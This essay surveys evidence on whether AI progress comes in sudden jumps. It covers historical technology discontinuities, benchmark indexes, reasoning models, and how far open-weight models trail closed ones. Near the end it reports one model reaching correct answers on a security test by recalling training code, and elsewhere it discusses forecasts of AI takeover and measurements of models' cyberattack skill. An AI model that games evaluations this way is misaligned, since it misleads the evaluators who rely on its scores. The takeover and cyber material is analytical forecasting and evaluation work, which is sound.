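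The trend in explosives was no help in predicting the atomic bomb, but measurements of atomic masses in the early twentieth century already hinted at how much energy uranium held. In the story *uncontrollable super powerful explosives*, a Gradualist and a Catastrophist do not yet know that nuclear weapons are possible. They can see the Sun, which proves that some far greater source of power exists, but they have no clear theory of it. Its author thinks AI forecasters are in the same position, with human intelligence in place of the Sun. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on trends alone, but it doesn't show that a jump is likely. People also knew from birds that flight was possible, and their first aeroplanes were still rather poor.

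### A sample of suspects

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so its results are a poor guide to technology in general. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and Google Images searches for abrupt graphs. They also offered rewards, which ranged from $50 to $500 according to Discover. They then picked cases that looked promising and had usable data.

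Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 per cent) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Some errors would instead undercount jumps, because the researchers studied certain trends for only part of their history, and because an event with poor records can't easily count as robust. Book prices, for example, fell sharply after the printing press, but they had apparently also fallen sharply when paper replaced parchment, and the data were too thin for the researchers to conclude much.

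The researchers admit that the data have many small faults. For example, Grace gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about one mile, but it is 17 kilometres in the project's own data, and the 227-year figure is based on that value. She would not be surprised if a more careful study changed one or two entries in the list of ten, but she would be surprised if it changed more than three. The selection of cases is a much bigger problem than these faults.

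### Sempere's fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had contributed research on ship sizes to the AI Impacts project, tried to avoid the problem by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, read about each and judged whether its progress had jumped. He decided 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

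Sempere's "big" is a looser standard than AI Impacts' "large and robust". He guessed that a third of his 12 technologies with big jumps would meet the stricter standard, which is 4 out of 50, or roughly one in ten. The big jumps came after an average of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginnings if those came later. From this he estimated that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, so one picked at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance each year.

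A member of the AI Impacts team thought the estimate of 4 out of 50 was reasonable but possibly too high. The group had itself studied eight of the 50 technologies. Leaving out one doubtful case, Sempere had rated seven of them as plausible big jumps, and the group had found large, robust jumps in three. Those results alone would suggest that more than a third pass the stricter test, but the rate for a single technology could be much lower. Some entries were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms, and a broad field will usually contain a jump somewhere. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to settle the matter.

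Sempere's judgements are also open to question. Another critic reviewed all 12 big jumps and readily accepted nuclear weapons and printing, but not petroleum, whose use rose sharply only because it was better than earlier fuels. Sempere also counted the transistor because one new type, invented in 1959, eventually allowed much smaller circuits, but computing power per dollar grew at almost the same rate before and after that invention. Sempere himself warned that someone interested in jumps will probably see too many.

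### From past jumps to a probability for AI

Sempere raised his estimate for AI to about a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with a 2 per cent chance each year if AI was the sort of technology that jumps. He admitted he had no principled method for this. The critic who questioned his 12 cases accepted a 24 per cent chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but put the chance of one just as AI reaches human level well below 5 per cent, before allowing for the possibility of being wrong. The critic noted that people had already worked hard on AI for sixty years, so they had probably made the easy gains, and that nobody could name a cause comparable to nuclear physics. A jump from ordinary life to the end of the world would also have to be far larger than almost anything in the historical record.

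The two estimates are closer than they sound. Sempere's numbers imply a 5 to 6 per cent chance of a jump in any particular decade. Most of the gap arises because one estimate covers AI's whole history and the other covers a single moment in it.

But a rate per year is probably the wrong place to start, because the moment in question is defined by a level of ability, not a date. A large jump takes very little time but spans a wide range of ability levels. In 1986 an engineer might have been waiting for a superconductor that worked at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is a cheap coolant. The chance of a jump in any one year was tiny, but when one came, it raised the record from 35 to 93 kelvins, passing 77 on the way.

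According to Grace, large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year but accounted for about 14 per cent of progress in an average trend. If AI were like these trends, it would have a 14 per cent chance of reaching human level during such a jump. This is too high, because AI Impacts chose trends that it suspected of jumping. In the trends that did have a large, robust jump, jumps accounted for 38 per cent of progress. If only one technology in ten is like that, as Sempere estimates, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. This crude calculation suggests that a forecast based on history should start at a few per cent, and that anyone who thinks a leap is likely needs an argument specific to AI.

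Defining a large jump as a century of progress is sensible for bridges, but AI moves much faster. The same critic imagined a secret American project that had been running for five years and had spent $1 trillion, ten thousand times the cost of the largest known AI projects at the time (about $100 million). The computing power used in the largest training runs was then growing about tenfold a year, so the project would have been less than four years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts would not have recorded even a moderate jump. But a rival would hardly have seen it as continuous progress. The frequency of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a three-year jump, which might be enough to put one developer far ahead.

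Smooth progress can also shock people who are not taking part in it. Another participant in the debate asked whether the growth of large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs.

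## Whether AI itself has progressed in jumps

AI Impacts studied two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, but they are weak evidence about models that also write programs, prove theorems and operate computers. To tell whether AI as a whole has jumped, forecasters need a measure that covers many skills and stays useful for years. The research group Epoch AI maintains such a measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

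### How the index works

A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is useful only for a while. It can't distinguish between weak models if it is so hard that they all score close to zero, or between strong models if it is so easy that they all score close to 100 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them.

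The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Together they determine the score the model should get:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores. It does not use release dates or computing power, so the method does not assume a steady rise. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

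A point on this scale has no natural meaning, but a given gain always multiplies the odds of success on a particular benchmark by the same factor. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by about 19 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but only triples them on WeirdML, a programming benchmark with a slope of 0.08. If the index rises in a straight line, the odds therefore grow exponentially, and nobody knows how to convert index points or odds into money or military power.

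### The trend and the record of November 2026

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI gets this figure by fitting a straight line to the 13 models that set records up to June 2026. The line fits them closely. The model furthest from it, GPT-5 Pro, was about two points below, which is less than two months of progress.

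On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The trend would have added about 2.3 points in the roughly two months between them, so the new model scored about 2.7 points higher than expected, equal to a little over two months of progress at the trend's pace.

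GPT-6 Astra had already been about three months ahead of the line, so Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead in total. By Epoch AI's method, a new record had a 90 per cent chance of being between roughly 164 and 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that range.

By the formula AI Impacts used for past technologies, this is a jump of less than half a year, and AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years. But the two latest records may be the start of a faster trend. Between June and November the highest score rose by 11.5 points, which would normally have taken nearly ten months. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, especially when a leading model's score is uncertain by about three points either way. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2, which makes it less likely that the record was a fluke.

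A model with a high score may still be unable to do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard the group expects of its employees. Pachocki wrote in his September 2026 essay that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, which is a reason to expect such gaps. The index consists of easily measured abilities, so it probably overstates how fast other abilities are improving.

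### Leaps on single tests

Progress on individual benchmarks has looked much more sudden. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Much of the rise came within half a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026, while GPT-5.5, released that April, reached about 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

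A steady gain in general capability can produce a leap like this. The last column below applies the index's formula to FrontierMath, with a difficulty of 156 and a slope of 0.3. Those two values fit the scores well, but they are not Epoch AI's.

| Model | Index | Actual Tier 4 score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, July 2025 | about 147.5 | about 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | below 10% | 14% |
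| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | about 75% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 97.6% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 scored about nine points higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.5, which is seven months of progress at the usual rate. The benchmark score rose sharply because those nine points happened to cover the range in which most of the problems became solvable. The same gain would have raised the score less on a benchmark with a shallower slope. Epoch AI estimates that a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML. At the current rate, those gains would take 11 months and two and a half years respectively.

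The match in the table is only suggestive. Two adjustable numbers can fit five scores fairly easily, Epoch AI revised the tier partway through, and the index relies heavily on mathematics and programming. Still, the scores can be explained without a sudden change in the models.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out what to do. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, calls the model a step change in what frontier systems can do. But on the index it was three months ahead of schedule. Kamradt may still be right about learning in new environments, because the index averages 41 benchmarks and can easily hide a jump in one ability.

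### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers were already debating such leaps in 2022 and 2023, when models were much weaker. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, models did hardly better than guessing at multi-digit arithmetic until they reached a certain size, and then improved rapidly.

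*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring often caused the leap. Suppose an answer has ten digits and gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 60 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right 0.6 per cent of the time. That rises to 11 per cent when it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, 60 per cent at 95 per cent, and 90 per cent at 99 per cent. In the paper's tests, the sudden improvements in arithmetic mostly became smooth when nearly correct answers got partial credit.

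All-or-nothing scoring explains the jumps in the graphs but does not remove the danger. An attacker who gets nine steps of a ten-step break-in right has still failed, so for many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the relevant measure. Partial credit is useful mainly as a warning, since it can show that a model is close to completing the whole task.

The scoring doesn't explain every case either. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than guessing, even with partial credit, until their error in predicting text, which declined smoothly, fell below a particular value. After that, they improved steadily.

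### Whether reasoning models broke the trend

The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for a real jump in AI's recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a jump in four measures: the index, a mathematics score, WeirdML, and the "time horizon" compiled by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

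Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It tested how well each predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

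The jump in September 2024 was small. The two lines on the index were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate of roughly 6 points a year. The steeper slope has mattered far more since then. The old line would have reached about 146 by November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 28 points above that, more than four years of progress at the old rate. Reasoning models were a breakthrough in the sense that one idea made a large gain possible, but most of the gain came gradually over the following two years.

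WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its whole history. It gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. Progress sped up mostly on measures of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can reward models for correct ones. It may have sped up much less in other kinds of work.

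The cause is also less certain than the change. Over the same few months, developers started using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predict the data well, so progress may have been accelerating gradually all along. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, includes a method for detecting accelerations that assumes a single breakpoint, though Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous.

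Reasoning models developed more gradually inside OpenAI than it looked from outside. Pachocki writes that a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results in mid-2023, more than a year before the public saw a reasoning model. He says he and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetimes. What looks like a jump to the public can therefore be the release of something that had been improving in private for a long time.

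### Scaling and the breaks of 2026

Pachocki sees new algorithms mostly as by-products of scaling, so he would count reasoning models as part of a longer trend. He notes that important ideas tend to come from people with a lot of computing power. Reasoning models fit this view, because a bigger model made the new method worth trying. In a follow-up essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he explains that GPT-4 was already good at working through problems in writing, which led the company to train models specifically to do it.

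But if important ideas come from laboratories with large computers, the reason could also be that they hire the best researchers. His view is also compatible with jumps. He admits that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI, and he expects the next few years to bring gains at least as large as those since 2023.

The follow-up, published in November 2026, proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models after pre-training, all measured on the same data from its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91.

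This record contains a much sharper break than the index does. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The two records are consistent if different kinds of progress drove the gains at different times. Pre-training improved slowly in 2024 and 2025 while the index sped up, so most of the gains in those years probably came from reasoning and other work done after pre-training. Pre-training sped up in 2026, but by November the index had risen only slightly above its earlier trend. Either the scores do not yet fully reflect the better pre-training, or a lower loss brings less general capability than it seems to. The loss figures come from one company and one set of code, so other developers would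 need to publish theirs before anyone could tell whether the whole frontier had sped up.

According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI doing the research. If that is right, the acceleration is not yet an example of recursive self-improvement.

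Pachocki also describes thresholds much like those Du and colleagues found. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year. Then it upgraded a model with a loss of about 0.76, and answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single chat thread. He expects more abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. At the 2026 rate, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

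Pachocki thus largely concedes Yudkowsky's 2021 point that a smooth curve for text prediction would not show when a particular ability would appear. He has the smoothest measure available and far more data than Yudkowsky had, but he still cannot predict the next ability from the graph.

He thinks AI research might be next. Simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years, so models that search for them could produce many advances in pre-training in quick succession, starting as early as 2027. Byrnes also believes that researchers have overlooked something simple, but he doubts that language models will find it. The mathematics results of 2026 are evidence against his view, though a proof is much easier to check than a new training method.

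### Why the decisive period has not been tested

The index suggests that progress has been gradual over the past two years. Its records stayed within two months of a straight line until the autumn of 2026, and even the introduction of reasoning models was only a modest jump. But the debate about takeoff concerns what happens when AI does most of the research, and people did most of the research behind these records.

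Yudkowsky compares AI to Fermi's reactor and expects nothing unusual until the feedback passes its threshold, so a smooth record before then fits his view. The record matters even less to Byrnes, who expects takeoff to come from a different kind of system. Christiano's test is about the world economy, which is still growing at close to its usual rate and has not begun the four-year doubling he predicts. Supporters of either view can therefore reasonably say that the period they disagree about has not happened yet, and two years of good data have done little to settle the disagreement.

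This feedback may now be starting. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimates AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that its newest model had not crossed the relevant threshold in its safety policy, but Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic cannot be that confident given METR's estimate. The 1.9 figure is close to the doubling that begins Christiano's illustration of a gradual takeoff, though his doubling is for the whole field rather than one company.

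Several forecasters brought their predictions forward after METR published its estimate. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline, and Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thinks many people have changed their minds too much, and warns that an uneventful 2027 would not prove there had been no risk.

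If the takeover Christiano fears did happen that soon, it would come before any four-year period in which world output doubled, as Yudkowsky predicted. This fear is consistent with Christiano's earlier view, since he always gave a fast takeoff a substantial chance. But the best-known advocate of gradual progress is now seriously worried about an outcome that would count as sudden by his own test.

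## How far followers trail the leaders

In arguing that no lead lasts, Christiano and Hanson assume that rivals can soon reproduce whatever the leader does. Several groups now measure how long this takes. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, but the same method works for companies or countries.

### Dating a lag

Researchers can measure a follower's lag by finding the first day a leading model reached the follower's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), does this with the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years on a common scale.

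The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had become the first closed model to reach that score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops at once. Suppose a follower releases a new model every four months, and each one matches what the leader had two months earlier. The lag is two months on each release day, grows to almost six just before the next release, and averages four, so an estimate depends on when someone measures it.

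Raschka's other figures, all measured on the day the weights came out, are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is the most informative because it shows how quickly the clearest recent breakthrough spread. OpenAI released its first reasoning models 130 days before R1 came out in January 2025, and with R1 anybody could download a model that reasoned about as well.

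Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap also widens and narrows in longer cycles. They divide the history of language models into an era of early scaling, an era of reasoning and the present era of agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. At the start of each era one laboratory jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. By their measure, open models have caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. The pattern is based on only three eras, and by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the leader usually has a better one.

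### Why the estimates differ

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leaders between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average covers every day in that period, so it includes the waits between releases. But Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it is plausibly as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. It recalculates the index many times from resampled test results, and the open model has to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI requires the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grows to six months.

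The stricter figure seems fairer because the gap in scores averaged 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that, by the more lenient rule, the lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models do not seem to have gained ground on general ability.

Open models may have narrowed the gap with the frontier on cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in mid-2026, puts the best open models four to seven months behind. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

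The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each need a specific skill, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. UK AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute has fewer of these networks and treats the result as weaker evidence, but the result suggests that followers are further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

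UK AISI warned that its results could not show whether open models would also match the large jumps closed models made in April 2026. One of those closed models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model, in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 turned flaws in the Chrome browser into complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that test, an open model almost matched one of the April jumps after about four months.

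Yet in October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave GLM-5.3 a longer lag, using Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The two GPT models came out six to seven months before October, but only four to five months before GLM-5.3. Much of the apparent disagreement with UK AISI therefore comes from measuring the lag to October instead of to GLM-5.3's release. Some of the disagreement is real, since Mythos Preview scored 165 on the index, five points above GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled it on the Chrome test.

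Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted separate curves to METR's time horizons for open and closed models. The curves are about 4.4 months apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Fitted curves smooth out the waits between releases, but they can mislead in other ways. Mozilla found that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead within a year, but hardly any other evidence suggests this will happen. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy.

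A single model can trail the frontier by different amounts on different tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a range of subjects. UK AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks and more than seven on simulated networks. Kimi K3 came close to the top on general tests in July 2026. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent on cyber tests on which the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent.

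| Measured by | What it compares | How it dates the lag | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Five open-weight models with the best public closed ones | On the day the weights came out | 64 to 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | Average over every day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber skills | From one release to the other | 4 to 7 months |
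| Barry | Open and closed models, cyber skills | As of October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of task | Distance between two fitted curves | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | Tested in April 2026 | 8 months |

### Lags between companies and countries

The leading companies are usually closer together, and they change places. In Epoch AI's data, Google took the top score with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and lost it to OpenAI two weeks later. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, scored 155. OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed that score 62 days earlier, on 5 February.

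Estimates of such short lags are not very certain. Epoch AI's range for Muse Spark's score is about 151 to 164, and at the recent rate of progress, an error of three points would change the estimated lag by two and a half months.

Google then fell well behind. In early September its new Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157, a level OpenAI had reached six months earlier, though Flash models are Google's smaller ones and may never have been meant to lead. On 13 October Google publicly released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. This tied it with Claude Fable 5.1, then six weeks old, and cut Google's lag from six months to six weeks.

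The gap between the United States and China overlaps with the gap between closed and open models, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two gaps are not the same. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese companies also haven't always done better by keeping their weights private. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, and three weeks later Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 2.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

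Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead at about seven months, close to CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models months behind, while people have kept saying that China is catching up. The timing of releases explains part of the discrepancy. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A comparison of the two countries in the week of its release would have shown a near tie.

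A follower can be three months behind on one of a firm's indexes and look much further behind on another. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, with models from several other American companies in between. But the firm had recently changed this index, and the new tests include some on which Chinese models do worse, such as how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports those scores and warns that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. Raschka's three months is a measurement, while the nine months is a projection that assumes tighter limits on chips and distillation will slow Chinese developers down.

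### A more crowded leaderboard

It is hard to tell from dates how many developers are close to the front. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) study this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, using data from LM Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. LM Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model should win about 64 per cent of contests against a model rated 100 points lower, and about 76 per cent against one rated 200 points lower.

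Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 per cent. The gap to the twentieth model shrank by 61 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. Some of this narrowing would happen even if no follower improved relative to the leader, because the tenth model is likely to be closer to the first when a leaderboard has more models. Because companies also release several models each, Raman and colleagues counted developers too, and found 2.4 times as many within 100 points of the leader as before.

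They also found that when a developer had been 10 points further behind in one category than in another, its new model typically gained 4.8 points more in that category. Developers therefore tend to reduce their weaknesses, though they keep some of their differences. For example, Google and Meta have been relatively strong in creative writing and weak in programming and mathematics.

This is good evidence that more developers can now satisfy ordinary users, but weaker evidence that they are close to the leader in ability. When two models both answer a question well, most voters cannot tell which could also have run a month-long research project, so their votes will split fairly evenly even if one is far more capable of such work.

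### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show mathematically how a gap can close on one measure while it widens on another. They compare a leader that spends exponentially more on training with a developer on a small fixed budget. Better chips and methods raise the effective computing power of both, but the leader's grows faster. If *P*(*C*) is the performance that effective computing power *C* buys, and the two developers start from the same *C*₀ and multiply it each year by *b* and by the smaller number *a*, then after *t* years

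gap = *P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀)

If performance has a ceiling, as a test score does at 100 per cent, this gap must eventually shrink towards zero. Fogelson and colleagues call such measures "meek", after the biblical meek who inherit the earth. If performance has no ceiling, the gap closes on well-behaved measures only when performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is itself extremely slow. In base 10, log log *C* rises from 1 to 2 as *C* goes from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. They call faster-growing measures, on which the gap never closes, "mighty".

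The same ability can often be measured both ways. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write programs. One checks the work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, while the other wants to hand over the longest possible job. In the invented figures below, a leading AI developer and a follower both start with models that make a mistake in one step out of five. Each year the leader cuts its error rate by three quarters and the follower cuts its error rate by half.

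| Year | Leader's success per step | Follower's success per step | Difference | Leader's average steps to a mistake | Follower's average steps to a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 98.75% | 95% | 3.75 points | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2.2 points | 320 | 40 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.75% | 1.2 points | 1,280 | 80 |

The first engineer would soon hardly care which model to use, while the second would find the leader's model sixteen times as useful by the fourth year. The follower also falls further behind in time, reaching the leader's first-year level one year late and its second-year level two years late.

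The mathematics is sound, but real followers do not have fixed budgets. Moonshot, Meta and Google all spend more as the frontier advances, and for three years the measured lags have stayed at a few months instead of growing steadily. Even so, a constant lag in time can mean a widening gap in capability, as it would in an intelligence explosion. If closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, a follower 4.4 months behind can manage tasks about 57 per cent as long as the leader's. The follower is about four hours short when the leader can do a ten-hour task, and 43 hours short when the leader can do a hundred-hour task.

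Fogelson and colleagues expect AI to spread widely in fields where a certain level of performance is good enough, and to stay concentrated in fields where it isn't. A tool that checks tax forms only needs to be accurate enough, but there may be no level of performance that is enough in a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks.

### Reasons to distrust the dates

Developers can train models to do well on well-known tests without making them much better at anything else. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in October, the best closed models did well on clearly defined jobs such as programming and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Both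 findings suggest that the true lag is longer than most estimates.

Memory can also inflate scores. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had evidently seen many of the original programs in training, and recalled code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so recall makes the scores less reliable but doesn't show that they favour followers.

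All these estimates also use public release dates, and leaders often have something better in private. OpenAI's first private results with reasoning came about a year and a half before DeepSeek-R1. They were surely weaker than R1, so the true lag was shorter than that, but probably longer than 130 days. The same problem affects followers to a lesser extent. Artificial Analysis was already testing Kimi K3 in mid-July, but Moonshot planned to publish the weights only at the end of the month, so Moonshot was about two weeks closer to the frontier than Raschka's date implies.

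Followers compare better with leaders when price is taken into account. UK AISI gave every model the same amount of text to work with on its simulated networks, rather than the same budget. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Claude run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a similar difference, found in November by the testing company Vals. In simulated break-ins, a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives at $2 to $3 an attempt, while an OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved 81 per cent at $17 to $46. However, extra attempts help less if a model always gets stuck at the same step. In the harder of the two simulations, DeepSeek's model reached 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's reached 27.

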